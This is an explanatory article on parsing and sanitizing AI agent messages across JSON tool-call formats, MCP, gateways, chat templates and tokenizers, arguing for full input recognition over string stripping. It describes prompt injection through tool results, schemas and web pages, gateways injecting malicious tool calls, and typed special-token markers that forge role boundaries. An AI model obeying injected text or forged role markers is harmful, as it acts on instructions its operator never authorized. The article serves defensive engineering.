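# Sanitizing structured agent messages, and why stripping forbidden strings keeps failing

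## What is an agent message, and which programs read it?

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. It sends the model text, carries out any action requested in the model's output, sends back the result, and repeats until the task ends. The model only reads text and writes a continuation. To look up the weather or cancel an order, it writes a request that ordinary software carries out.

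The request, the outcome and the rest of the conversation travel between programs as structured messages. Several programs parse each message (turn its bytes into fields and values) before it has any real-world effect. Attackers try to plant instructions or fake structure in these messages. A common defense is to delete forbidden strings from the input and process what remains, but this has a poor record. Researchers in language-theoretic security (LangSec), which treats input handling as a problem about formal languages, argue that a program should instead check the whole input against a definition of valid input before acting on any of it.

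### A weather lookup in full

An agent message is one unit of an agent's conversation. It has a role, which identifies who the message comes from, and one or more content blocks. The usual roles are system (the operator's standing instructions), user, assistant (the model) and tool. A content block is a typed piece of the message, which can be text, an image, a file, a tool call or a tool result. A tool call is the model's request to run a named function with given arguments, and a tool result is what the function returned.

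Most current systems write all this in JSON, a text format that builds data out of strings, numbers, lists and objects, where an object is a set of named fields in braces. JSON Schema is a companion notation, itself written in JSON, for stating which fields a piece of data should have, of which types and with which allowed values. A developer who wants to offer the model a weather tool declares it with a schema:

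```json
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Current weather for a place",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string"},
     "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}},
   "required": ["location"]}}
```

A user then asks about Paris. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lays out, the exchange looks like this:

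```json
[
  {"role": "user",
   "content": "What is the weather in Paris?"},

  {"role": "assistant",
   "content": [
     {"type": "tool_use",
      "id": "toolu_17",
      "name": "get_weather",
      "input": {"location": "Paris", "unit": "celsius"}}]},

  {"role": "user",
   "content": [
     {"type": "tool_result",
      "tool_use_id": "toolu_17",
      "content": "15 degrees, light rain"}]}
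]
```

The `id` matches the result to its call, which matters when a model makes several calls at once. After the third message, the model has the information it needs and writes an ordinary sentence for the user. The weather service's output arrives in a message whose role is `user`. This format uses that role both for text a person typed and for text a machine returned, and only the block type distinguishes them.

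### The same call in other formats

OpenAI has an older interface, Chat Completions, and a newer one, Responses. GPT-6 Astra accepts tool calls only through Responses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), by contrast, is a standard for messages between agents and tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, MCP is based on JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for asking another program to run a function by sending the function's name and parameters as JSON. The main software libraries for MCP are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

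| Format | The call | Its arguments | The result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | an item of type `function_call` | JSON text inside a string | an item of type `function_call_output` |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | an entry in the assistant message's `tool_calls` list | JSON text inside a string | a message with role `tool` |
| Anthropic Messages | a `tool_use` block in an assistant message | a JSON object | a `tool_result` block in a user message |
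| MCP | a request with method `tools/call` | a JSON object | a response with a `content` list |

The formats disagree even on what to call the schema: `parameters` for OpenAI, `input_schema` for Anthropic, `inputSchema` for MCP. An MCP tool call has no role at all. But the difference with the most consequences is in the third column. Under OpenAI's format the Paris call reads:

```json
{"type": "function_call",
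 "call_id": "call_17",
 "name": "get_weather",
 "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris\", \"unit\": \"celsius\"}"}
```

The value of `arguments` is a string containing JSON. A program that parses the outer message must then parse this string to find Paris. The sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling* does this with `json.loads` in Python, `JSON.parse` in JavaScript and `json.Unmarshal` in Go, three parsers written by different people.

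An agent that gets its tools from an MCP server uses two formats in one lookup. The provider's format carries the call from the model to the application, and MCP carries it from the application to the tool.

### The path of the Paris call

For example, an application might use tools hosted on an MCP server and send its requests through a gateway. The application first sends its tool definitions and the conversation so far to the provider, the company that runs the model. It either resends the whole history with every request or, in OpenAI's Responses interface, refers to a stored response.

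The provider uses a chat template, a rule that turns a list of messages into the single sequence a model reads. OpenAI puts the tool definitions in the system message, in a syntax the model has seen in training. The model writes its tool call as text. The first parser is the provider's software, which has to find the call in that text and build an object from it. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes how some APIs then give the client the raw argument text, while others give it a parsed object. If the application asked for streaming, the arguments arrive in fragments, and the client has to join them before parsing.

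A gateway, also known as an API router, sits between the application and one or more providers and takes care of keys, load and billing. Many gateways translate between formats as well. API7's *Protocol Reference* is unusually frank about what one such translation, from Anthropic's format to OpenAI's, does to a message:

- It turns `tool_use` blocks into `tool_calls` entries, and `tool_result` blocks into messages with role `tool`.
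- It rewrites tool names that break OpenAI's naming rules and restores them in the response.
- It passes a document to the model in a field meant for images.
- It builds the new request from a list of known fields, so a field outside the list vanishes, and nothing in the response reveals the loss.

Before its June release, Envoy AI Gateway (2026) had a problem similar to API7's, silently dropping images and reasoning blocks in the same kind of translation. Nobody intended harm in either case, but the model could receive a different message from the one the application sent.

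The SDK, the software library the application uses to build, send and read messages, handles the response next. It turns the provider's response into objects in the application's programming language. In OpenAI's format, the arguments are still a string at this point, and the application or its agent framework (the layer that runs the loop) parses them. The framework then looks up `get_weather` by name and often checks the arguments against the schema.

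Before the call runs, a guard approves or denies it. The guard may be a person. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer mark a tool so that the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. The guard may also be code. Anthropic lets developers of Claude agents check a call first with hooks, which are the developer's own scripts, then with rules, and then with a callback function that handles whatever the earlier steps leave open. The callback can also rewrite the message by returning changed arguments, such as a cleaned-up file path, and Anthropic then runs the tool with those arguments.

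The executor is the program that runs the approved call. In the Paris case it is the MCP server, so the application re-encodes the call as a `tools/call` request, and the server decodes that into its own data structures. A server's developer may never see the schema. Model Context Protocol's *Structured output* shows that the Python SDK derives it from the function's signature and wraps a bare number such as 15 in an object with a field named `result`.

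Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) requests sent over the web have also carried the method and the tool's name in HTTP headers, the short labeled lines that precede the body of a web request. The protocol's maintainers added these headers so that gateways can route and authorize calls without parsing JSON. As a result, the tool's name appears in two places in one request, and the gateway may read one while the server reads the other.

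The result then goes back to the model. The framework wraps the server's text in a `tool_result` block, the SDK writes it out as JSON, the gateway may translate it, and the chat template places "15 degrees, light rain" in the same sequence as the operator's instructions and the user's question. By then, five or six programs, often written in more than one programming language, may have parsed the arguments, and several have written them out again. JSON leaves some choices to each parser, so two programs can read the same bytes as different messages.

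Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. For server tools, Anthropic runs most of the programs that read the message.

### Where outsiders can write

The most familiar way for an attacker to reach an agent is through text that the model reads. Whoever runs the weather service decides what goes into the tool result, and whoever writes a web page, shared document or email decides what an agent reads when it opens one. In prompt injection, such text gets the model to follow instructions its operator did not authorize. This route is limited because, as Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, an outsider's bytes reach a later tool call only if the model copies them there, and the model may rewrite, shorten or refuse them.

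An outsider can also reach the model through a tool's published schema. An application gathers the tool definitions from all its MCP servers and shows them to the model, so third-party text enters the model's input before the user has asked for anything. OpenAI puts these definitions in the system message, alongside the operator's instructions. The schema also determines which arguments a validator will accept. MCP requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server.

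The application assembles the message history, but it doesn't have to keep its own copy. If it accepts the history from a browser or phone app, the user can write the assistant's past messages and the tool results as well as their own questions. The role `assistant` then doesn't prove that the model wrote a message.

Finally, someone may alter the bytes in transit. Encryption does not prevent this when a gateway is involved, because the encrypted connection ends at the gateway and a new one starts there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gateway therefore holds prompts, tool calls and results in plain text, and that the agent cannot tell the provider's real response from a substitute. Some operators abuse this access. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues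 of 428 commodity routers, of which 9 (about 2%) injected malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. These rates are low, but a coding agent runs its tools with the developer's authority, so even one altered command can do harm.

These positions give an attacker very different amounts of control. Someone who controls a gateway can write any bytes, while someone who writes a web page has to get them past the model first. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, who study the content, schema and transit positions, report their results separately for that reason. A defense that works against a hostile web page may still fail against a hostile gateway.

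### Stripping, escaping, validating, recognizing

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate tool inputs and sanitize tool outputs, but it defines neither "validate" nor "sanitize", and programmers use both words for several different operations. As a harmless example of how these operations differ, suppose the weather tool looks up places in a database using SQL, a query language in which an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text, and a user asks about L'Aquila, a city in Italy.

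Stripping the apostrophe from "L'Aquila" leaves "LAquila", and the lookup fails because no such place exists. Worse for security, the program is now processing a string that nobody sent and that it has not checked.

Escaping keeps the apostrophe but writes it in a form that the next program will read as plain text. In SQL, that means doubling it. But each escape is right for only one reader. The SQL form is wrong in JSON, in a web page and in a command line. Whoever applies the escape has to know which program reads the text next, which is hard on a path with six readers.

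Schema validation checks data that a parser has already produced. Here, the schema requires `location` to be a string and `unit` to be one of two allowed words. L'Aquila is a valid `location`, as is any other text, because the only requirement for that field is that it be a string.

A recognizer starts from a definition of every acceptable input. It checks the whole input against that definition and accepts or rejects it without repairing it. For place names, the definition might allow letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes up to some length. The recognizer would then accept L'Aquila and reject a name containing a semicolon rather than strip the semicolon out. Later steps use only the recognizer's output, never the original bytes. The line between recognizing and validation is blurry, since a strict parser followed by a tight schema is close to a recognizer. Accepted input can still need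 escaping, as the apostrophe in L'Aquila does when the program builds the SQL query.

Von Hippel and Miyazono argue for applying this idea to agents in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*. One hosting company told them in 2025 that about a third of its customers' requests involved tool calls, and they say developers tend to build parsers for model output piece by piece, as demand arises. In their example, a database tool runs whatever SQL the model writes, when it could first check that the query belongs to a small, safe subset of the language. They add that a parser for model output can assume nothing about what it will receive, and that when parsing fails, it should return an error clear enough for the model to try again. Because the model can retry, rejecting invalid input outright is less disruptive for agents than for most software. According to Anthropic, Claude corrects and retries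 an invalid tool call two or three times before apologizing to the user.

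## Why should input be fully recognized before it is processed?

The central rule of language-theoretic security is to reject invalid input entirely, even when most of it looks fine. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began working out the theory in 2009. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) is its fullest early statement.

LangSec writers treat the inputs a program ought to accept as a formal language, which is a set of strings. Any program that takes input therefore has to decide whether each input belongs to the set. The code that decides is the program's recognizer, and developers often write it without planning to. *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans*, a one-page summary of the theory, describes the usual result as ad hoc checks spread through the program and mixed in with the processing. LangSec writers call this a shotgun parser.

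A shotgun parser starts processing a message before it has checked all of it. Suppose a tool call lists two changes to a hotel booking, cancelling Friday and then booking Saturday. The executor cancels Friday, then finds that the second entry has no date and returns an error. The guest now has no room, even though the message was never valid. A recognizer would have checked the whole list before anything changed the booking. The group's mission statement, *LangSec*, therefore denies processing code access to the raw bytes.

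A program can enter many more states than its developers planned for. Attackers can use input that slips past the checks to push it into one of these unplanned states, where its code keeps running on assumptions that no longer hold and carries it into further unplanned states. An attacker who learns how these states connect can choose input that steers the program through them. The input then acts as a program, with the unplanned states as the computer that runs it. Exploit developers call this accidental computer a weird machine. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that computing power in input-handling code is a kind of privilege, and that designers should grant only as much of it as the format needs.

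### One certificate, two names

The discussion so far has covered one program with one recognizer, but two programs normally read the same agent message. The early work that made LangSec's case most vividly also concerned two programs reading the same data.

When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks the site's certificate, which is in the X.509 format. To get a certificate, the site's owner sends a request to a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust. The authority reads the site's name in the request, checks that the owner controls that name, and signs a certificate. Later the browser reads the name from the signed certificate. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) showed that the authority and the browser could read different names from the same data. An attacker could then get a certificate for a site they owned and use it to impersonate another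 site without breaking the signature.

They found several causes:

- A request could contain more than one name. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first. Microsoft's library trusted all of them, and Firefox's trusted only the last.
- Some unusual ways of writing a field's identifier made Microsoft's library treat the field as a name, while other software skipped it as unknown.
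- Some libraries treated a null character as the end of the name, and others treated it as one more character.

No single party could fix this, because the remedies that Kaminsky and colleagues list fall to browser makers, library maintainers and certificate authorities. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, reports more than 20 such disagreements between the X.509 libraries of the time.

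A parser differential occurs when two programs read the same bytes as different messages. Momot and colleagues describe one in Android, where a verifier written in Java checked the signature on an app package and an installer written in C++ unpacked it. The two programs read the package's contents differently, so an attacker could install something the verifier had never checked. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both jobs.

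A guard and an executor can be related in the same way as that verifier and installer. The guard approves a tool call based on its own parse, and the executor runs the call based on its own. Sassaman and colleagues make a similar point about intrusion detection systems, which monitor traffic to a vulnerable program. To catch an attack reliably, the system has to interpret the traffic exactly as the program does. Adding such a system replaces the problem of validating input with the problem of showing that two parsers are equivalent, which they consider "hardly an improvement in the long run."

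### How much power does a recognizer need?

Two recognizers are equivalent if they accept exactly the same inputs. Whether anyone can show that they are equivalent depends on the language they recognize. Linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal languages into classes by the kind of grammar that generates them. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) describes the machine that matches each class. In the table, a stack is a memory in which the machine can add or remove only the top item.

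| Class | Machine | Small example | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | fixed, finite memory | four digits, a hyphen, two digits | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | a stack, with at most one possible move at each step | balanced brackets, as in `[[][]]` | decidable |
| Context-free | a stack, with a choice of moves | words that read the same backwards, as in `abba` | undecidable in general |
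| Context-sensitive | memory in proportion to the input's length | a word written twice, as in `abcabc` | undecidable |
| Unrestricted | a Turing machine, that is, a general computer | computer programs that eventually stop | undecidable |

A machine with fixed memory can't check whether brackets balance, because they can nest more deeply than it can count. A machine with a stack can do this by pushing an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. Recognizing mirrored words also takes a stack, but the machine can't tell where the middle is, so it has to try every possible midpoint. A stack doesn't help with recognizing a word written twice, because it returns the last letter first.

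A recognizer that is too weak for its language will get some inputs wrong. Several tools for stopping SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes the structure of a database query, modeled the allowed queries with a finite-state machine. The developers of one such tool wrote that they had not found real code that builds the nested structures this model would miss. Sassaman and colleagues checked the grammar of PostgreSQL, a popular database, and found four rules that produce such structures. Patterson's tool, Dejector, which she and Robert Hansen presented in 2005, avoids the problem by accepting only queries that fit a reduced version of PostgreSQL's grammar, limited to the rules that a set of known-good queries uses. Because Dejector takes its rules from the database's own grammar, the two grammars can't diverge, but Dejector is tied to one revision of the database's parser.

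"Undecidable" in the last column means that no program can give the right answer for every pair of recognizers, though particular pairs may still be easy to settle. Géraud Sénizergues proved around the turn of the century that a program can always decide equivalence for deterministic context-free languages. LangSec advises keeping message formats at or below this level so that equivalence stays decidable.

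The advice is good, but the theorem supports it less directly than LangSec texts suggest. The guaranteed procedure may be far too slow to use. According to *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018), the best known upper limit on its running time is a stack of exponents whose height grows with the input (the class TOWER). Momot and colleagues concede that it is "hardly practical for software developers" to verify their parsers this way. The theorem also applies only to grammars and stack machines, whereas most parsers are hand-written code in a general-purpose language. No procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs agree, however simple their input is. A developer gets the benefit only by generating the parser from a grammar or writing it so that it plainly follows one.

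More important, equivalence in this sense means only that two recognizers accept the same inputs. The X.509 libraries could all accept a certificate with several names and still differ in which name they used. This is why Sassaman and colleagues look for differentials by giving two implementations the same input and comparing the structures they build. A stricter definition could have prevented the X.509 mismatch by making a second name invalid.

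Their 2011 report also wrongly states that all unambiguous context-free grammars, those that give each string only one structure, are deterministic. The mirrored words in the table are a counterexample, since they have an unambiguous grammar but no deterministic machine. *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved* (2022) points out that most unambiguous grammars are not deterministic. It was still unknown that year whether equivalence is decidable for unambiguous grammars, so removing every ambiguity from a format is not enough to guarantee decidable equivalence.

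### Where agent messages fall

Agent messages are nested. A message contains content blocks, a tool result can contain further blocks, and a tool's arguments can contain objects inside objects. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) presents an agent language designed to stay deterministic context-free. O'Connor argues that such nesting rules out regular languages and makes deterministic context-free the smallest class that will do. Momot and colleagues say that JSON can stay within that class "if complex inner dependencies can be avoided." Agent formats have several inner dependencies. Their classification below is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

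A JSON object should not contain the same key twice, for much the same reason that a certificate should not contain two names. If keys can be any text of any length, a deterministic stack machine cannot enforce this rule. If one could check that two keys differ, swapping its "accept" and "reject" answers would essentially give a machine that checks that two keys are the same. That is the `abcabc` problem, which no deterministic stack machine can solve.

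A closed set of allowed keys removes the difficulty. The weather tool's arguments have two possible keys, `location` and `unit`, so a recognizer only has to store which of them it has already read. There are four possibilities (neither, only `location`, only `unit`, or both). With ten allowed keys there are 1,024, which still takes a fixed amount of memory. For nested objects, the machine puts this record on the stack when it enters an inner object and restores it when it leaves, so the format stays deterministic context-free. Rejecting unknown fields therefore also makes duplicates much easier to rule out.

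A tool result has to repeat the ID of an earlier tool call. If IDs can be any length, checking this is the `abcabc` problem again, which no stack machine can solve. A length limit makes the set of IDs finite, but a machine with a separate state for each possible ID would be impractically large, so programs keep a table of open calls and look the ID up. This fits LangSec if the lookup is a separate step after recognition and before any action. Sassaman and colleagues also separate the question of whether a message fits the grammar from whether the protocol's current state allows it. Momot and colleagues similarly leave checksums and signatures out of the grammar.

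The `type` field of a content block determines which other fields belong in it. A machine with fixed memory can check this dependency if the list of block types is short and closed. Momot and colleagues give a similar, harmless example that such a machine can recognize, in which a message starts with 1 and a time or with 2 and a count. The same applies to a list of tools, as long as the recognizer changes when the list does. Sassaman and colleagues write that a grammar is at least context-sensitive whenever one element's value influences the structure of another part, but these examples show that the rule is too broad. Read literally, it would mean that a stack machine could not recognize any content block.

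In OpenAI's format, a tool call's arguments are a string, and a recognizer for the outer message accepts any string there, including one that isn't JSON. The message isn't fully recognized until some program recognizes the string's contents too, and a gateway or guard may already have acted on the message by then.

O'Connor rates today's protocols much lower than this, placing MCP and agents based on language models in the unrestricted class at the bottom of the table. But his rating covers the whole path from message to effect, including tools that run arbitrary code, whereas the analysis above concerns only the message's form. Both ratings can be right, because a recognizer can establish that a call to a code-running tool is well formed, even though no recognizer can tell in general what the code will do.

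### Seven ways to get it wrong

Momot and colleagues turned LangSec's principles into a list of errors that a code reviewer could report. They wanted to replace the advice to "be more careful" with findings specific enough to act on.

| Error | What goes wrong | A published case |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | checks are mixed with processing | Rails, a web framework, passed file paths on without checking them fully |
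| Non-minimalist input handling | the parser offers more computing power than the job needs | Elasticsearch, a search engine, accepted scripts in a full programming language |
| Language beyond deterministic context-free | validity is hard or impossible to check | TrueType fonts can contain programs |
| Differing interpretations | two components read the same input differently | the Android verifier and installer |
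| Incomplete specification | the standard leaves cases open | an obsolete way of agreeing on keys in OpenSSL |
| Overloaded field | one field has two jobs | a key number in a clock-setting protocol could also mean "no authentication required" |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | the program carries on when it should reject | Heartbleed, in which OpenSSL answered requests that misstated their own length |

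Some of these have close parallels in agent formats. For example, Anthropic uses the `user` role for both people's words and tool results, which is close to an overloaded field.

Momot and colleagues read the reports on all 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received an official number between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimate that avoiding the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attribute 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. The 12 that would have remained were mostly cryptographic or involved the timing of parallel operations.

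These are hindsight judgments by people who favor the theory, and other measures would also have prevented some of the bugs. Many of the shotgun-parsing cases involved overlong input, for example, and a programming language with automatic bounds checks might have stopped some of those. The same people traced none of the 47 bugs to an input language beyond deterministic context-free. In this sample, failure to check all input first and reject what fails explains many of the bugs, but the theorems that set LangSec apart explain none. Agent developers can adopt the habit of checking first without proving anything about their grammars.

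Momot and colleagues argue that a program that finds something illegal in its input should reject the input instead of discarding the illegal part and keeping the rest, as blocklist stripping does. Attackers like to write input that is harmless until the receiving program tries to correct it. If a program must support a client that sends malformed messages, its developers should add that message form to the specification, where reviewers can see it.

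### Postel's advice and its critics

This strictness contradicts one of the best-known rules of Internet engineering. Jon Postel, who edited many of the early standards, advised implementers in 1980 to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. The rule helped software from different authors work together while the specifications were still rough.

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, argue that programmers have read too much into the principle, which asks programs to tolerate technical errors "where the meaning is still clear." They note that nobody can judge this from one message alone, because it depends on what other messages the sender could have meant. Clarity is therefore a property of the whole format, and only formats that are easy to parse have it. In an example from a 1989 standard, a program receives an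 error code it doesn't know and carries on. This is safe because an unknown code in a fixed-length field does not change how the program reads the rest of the message. Tolerating a damaged length field is unsafe, since the program may misread everything after it. They propose replacing Postel's wording with "Be definite about what you accept."

The Internet's standards community later moved partway toward this view. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) write that tolerating unexpected input is no longer best practice in all scenarios. Their main concern is whether systems will still work together in ten or twenty years. When receivers accept a faulty message, its sender has no reason to fix it, and eventually every new program has to accept the same fault. They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts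 web traffic, in which some servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. So many of these servers were in use that client developers had to arrange their messages around the bug. Thomson and Schinazi recommend responding to faulty messages with explicit errors and keeping specifications up to date.

Thomson and Schinazi also show how strictness can fail. The standard for BGP, which network operators use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset its session after receiving an invalid update. Few implementers followed this rule, and many networks handled such updates more gently. A later standard documented the gentler practice and gave precise rules for responding to different errors. The response to a bad update is still defined, but it isn't always outright rejection. They also limit their advice to software that people can update,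 and the document records "broad but not unanimous approval" within the board, because some in the community doubted how widely the advice applied.

Agent software seems to meet their conditions. The formats are young, which is when they say tolerance does the most lasting harm, and developers update the libraries often. But the argument applies less well in one respect, because strict errors improve an ecosystem only when a developer notices them and fixes the sender. If the sender is a model that retries after reading the error, the task may succeed without anyone learning of the fault. Developers would need to log the rejected calls to get the benefit.

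### Does a grammar help when the content is prose?

Much of what an agent reads is ordinary language, and nobody has a grammar that separates safe prose from dangerous prose. O'Connor notes that deciding whether an arbitrary natural-language message will cause harm would require solving undecidable problems. On this view, LangSec suits certificates and packets but does not address what is new about agents.

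The prose in an agent message travels inside a structure that has a grammar. Roles, block types, tool names and most arguments have a limited number of valid forms, and a recognizer can enforce them, which can stop a malformed call from reaching the executor. This does little to check the prose itself, because the definition of a valid text block is roughly "any string of characters." Hostile text fits that definition as well as friendly text does, so the recognizer is correct to accept both.

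In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) identified this gap in older software. Poll separates flaws in processing input, such as parser bugs, from flaws in forwarding it to another system. In SQL injection, the database parses its input correctly and works as designed. The flaw is that an outsider's text can reach such a powerful interface without proper constraints. Poll observes that nearly all the work presented at the annual LangSec workshop concerned processing flaws, and that the taxonomy of Momot and colleagues omits many causes of forwarding flaws. Prompt injection looks much more like a forwarding flaw, because it needs no parser bug. Poll's remedies include narrower interfaces between systems and data types that record which text came from an untrusted source.

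The case for LangSec is stronger where the model's output becomes a command. Von Hippel and Miyazono, who call the security of current AI systems "inherently, a language-theoretic problem," concentrate on this output. They consider both tool calls and structured outputs, in which a developer asks the model for data in a fixed shape. At the hosting company where a third of requests involved tool calls, another 21.2% involved structured outputs, with little overlap. So about half of that company's requests called for output that a recognizer could check.

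Their evidence about how developers handle such output is thin. They surveyed five startup founders through the private network of Y Combinator, a startup investor, and they call the results anecdotal. Four of the five used structured outputs or small special-purpose languages, and only one had written a custom parser. If anything, this counts against their worry about improvised parsers spreading, but five answers are too few to settle it.

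Their claim is also broader than their examples support. They want a safety system that could enforce policies such as "the database tool never deletes data" and "the weather tool makes no more than 100 queries per second." A grammar that admits only simple read queries would do much to enforce the database policy. But no grammar for a single message can enforce the limit on weather queries, which requires a counter because the 101st call can look exactly like the first.

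## How does plain text turn into a role boundary?

Before a model reads an agent message, software converts the JSON into one long sequence of numbers, in which a few reserved numbers mark where each message starts and who it comes from. If the software also converts boundary markers in ordinary text into these reserved numbers, someone can create a boundary by typing the right characters. This can happen even when a program has already recognized every field of the message.

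### From a list of messages to a row of numbers

The chat template does the first part of the conversion. It is a short program, usually written in the templating language Jinja, that goes through the messages in order and writes a role marker, the content, and often an end marker for each one. A model needs the markers it saw in training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to its Transformers library, describes two chat models that share a base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

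Some templates do more than insert markers. A template that the French AI company Mistral published for its first models stops with an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate. OpenAI's library for its downloadable gpt-oss models rewrites each tool's JSON Schema as a type definition in the style of the programming language TypeScript. The model would therefore receive the `get_weather` schema in a different notation from the one the tool's developer wrote. The library can also leave out the model's earlier reasoning.

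Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continues by writing a reply. Without that marker, it might continue the user's message instead. The model has to infer who is speaking only from the markers around the text.

The tokenizer then maps the text to numbers. It has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces, called tokens, each with its own number. A common word is often a single token, and a rare one may take several. The gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A few entries are special tokens, which mark structure and have no linguistic content. Mistral lists special tokens for system prompts, tool definitions, tool calls, tool results and stretches of reasoning, in addition to the markers for users' messages.

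Mistral's *Tokenizers* includes a short example. For the model Mistral Small 3.1, a user message that reads "Hello, how are you?" becomes these nine numbers:

```text
1, 3, 22177, 1044, 2606, 1584, 1636, 1063, 4
```

The 1 marks the start of the sequence, the 3 marks the start of the user's message, and the 4 marks its end. The six numbers between the 3 and the 4 encode the greeting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls role markers "structural delimiters that the model learns to parse." The model is therefore one of the parsers that handle the message, and the only one that learned its grammar from examples.

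### The same characters, two readings

Suppose an invented format uses `%USER%` to open a user's message, `%MODEL%` to open the model's and `%END%` to close either one. The tokenizer reserves the numbers 1, 2 and 3 for them. A developer who is learning the format asks the model, "What does %MODEL% mean?" The template joins everything into one string:

```text
%USER%What does %MODEL% mean?%END%%MODEL%
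```

The string contains `%MODEL%` twice. The developer typed the first, and the template added the second. In this toy vocabulary, "What" is 40, "does" is 41, "mean" is 42, the question mark is 43, the percent sign is 44 and "MODEL" is 45. Leaving spaces aside, the result depends on how the software calls the tokenizer:

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Tokenize the joined string and recognize markers anywhere in it | `1, 40, 41, 2, 42, 43, 3, 2` |
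| Tokenize the content by itself with special tokens disabled, then add the markers as numbers | `1, 40, 41, 44, 45, 44, 42, 43, 3, 2` |

The first method turns the developer's `%MODEL%` into a real marker, so the user's message seems to end after "What does" and the model's turn seems to begin with "mean?" The second method turns the typed marker into three ordinary tokens, and only the template's marker has the number 2.

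This case involved no attack, but an attacker can use the same flaw to make part of a web page look like a message from the user or the operator. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to resolve conflicting instructions by role, in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Text in a tool result starts at the bottom of that order, so forging any other role would give it more authority. Researchers have found that agents are more likely to obey text in tool output when it contains forged role markers.

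The developers of llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models, note that once the template's output is a plain string, telling real markers from injected ones "becomes impossible." This is because two different message lists can produce the same string. One list has a single user message that contains markers, and the other has several messages with those markers between them. The string doesn't record which list it came from, so no later program can repair it.

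AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the problem to SQL injection, as software developer Willison (2024) reported in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. The comparison fits because the fault, as in Poll's forwarding flaws, lies in how one program passes text to the next. Database programmers largely solved their version of the problem with parameterized queries, which send the query's structure and the user's values separately. Tokenizing structure and content separately does the same for a chat template.

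### Mistral's two paths

Encoding messages separately isn't enough to protect role boundaries. Mistral's software did this with the company's first tokenizer, but the markers around a user's message were ordinary text inside the message's string. Mistral's *Control Tokens* points out that a user could type the same characters and "nothing stops him." The tokenizer had no reserved numbers for these markers, so it could encode a typed marker and a real one the same way.

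Mistral replaced the textual markers in its second tokenizer with control tokens, another name for special tokens. The software encodes the user's text, then puts the numbers 3 and 4 around the result. The tokenizer is never given a written form of these markers, so no text that passes through it can produce them. The change also saved space, because each textual marker might have taken three tokens.

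Mistral describes its own method as converting a request directly to integers, whereas Transformers converts the request to a string first. The company's open-source library, mistral-common, still has a function that validates a complete chat request and returns integers. Internally, the library uses separate functions to encode text and look up control tokens.

This protection is part of the software, however, so other software that runs the model may not have it. For people who preferred Transformers, Mistral also published Jinja templates for its later tokenizers. These templates write the control tokens as text, which the tokenizer then has to convert back into the reserved numbers wherever it appears in the string. vLLM, an open-source server for running models, avoids this by sending Mistral chats to Mistral's own function. Its developers warn in a code comment that the plain `encode`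 function "should never be used" for chat.

The two routes also produced different spacing. SentencePiece, the library behind Mistral's early tokenizers, adds a space at the start of every string it encodes. Encoding three messages separately therefore adds three spaces, and template writers had to insert matching ones by hand. Some users got better results from custom templates with different spacing. The mismatch did not harm security, but it shows how hard it is to keep two implementations of even a simple format identical.

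### Defaults in other libraries

In Transformers, the `split_special_tokens` setting controls whether the tokenizer splits text that spells a marker into ordinary tokens or turns it into the special token. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* gives the default as `False`, which produces the special token. Willison tried both settings on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The default produced one token, number 32001, and splitting produced six ordinary tokens.

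Turning the setting on would not fix the joined string, because the tokenizer would split the template's markers along with the user's, leaving the model with no markers. The default suits a developer who writes an entire prompt by hand, including the markers, and wants the tokenizer to recognize them. To protect untrusted content, a developer has to encode it separately, with splitting on, and then add the markers.

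The documentation suggests that `apply_chat_template`, the Transformers function that most developers use for chats, can mix content with structure. The function can return its result as a finished string, and Mistral describes the Transformers route as passing through a string. By default, the tokenizer turns marker text in a string into markers, though the tokenizer for a particular model can override this. Willison thought the function should handle this correctly, but he wanted confirmation.

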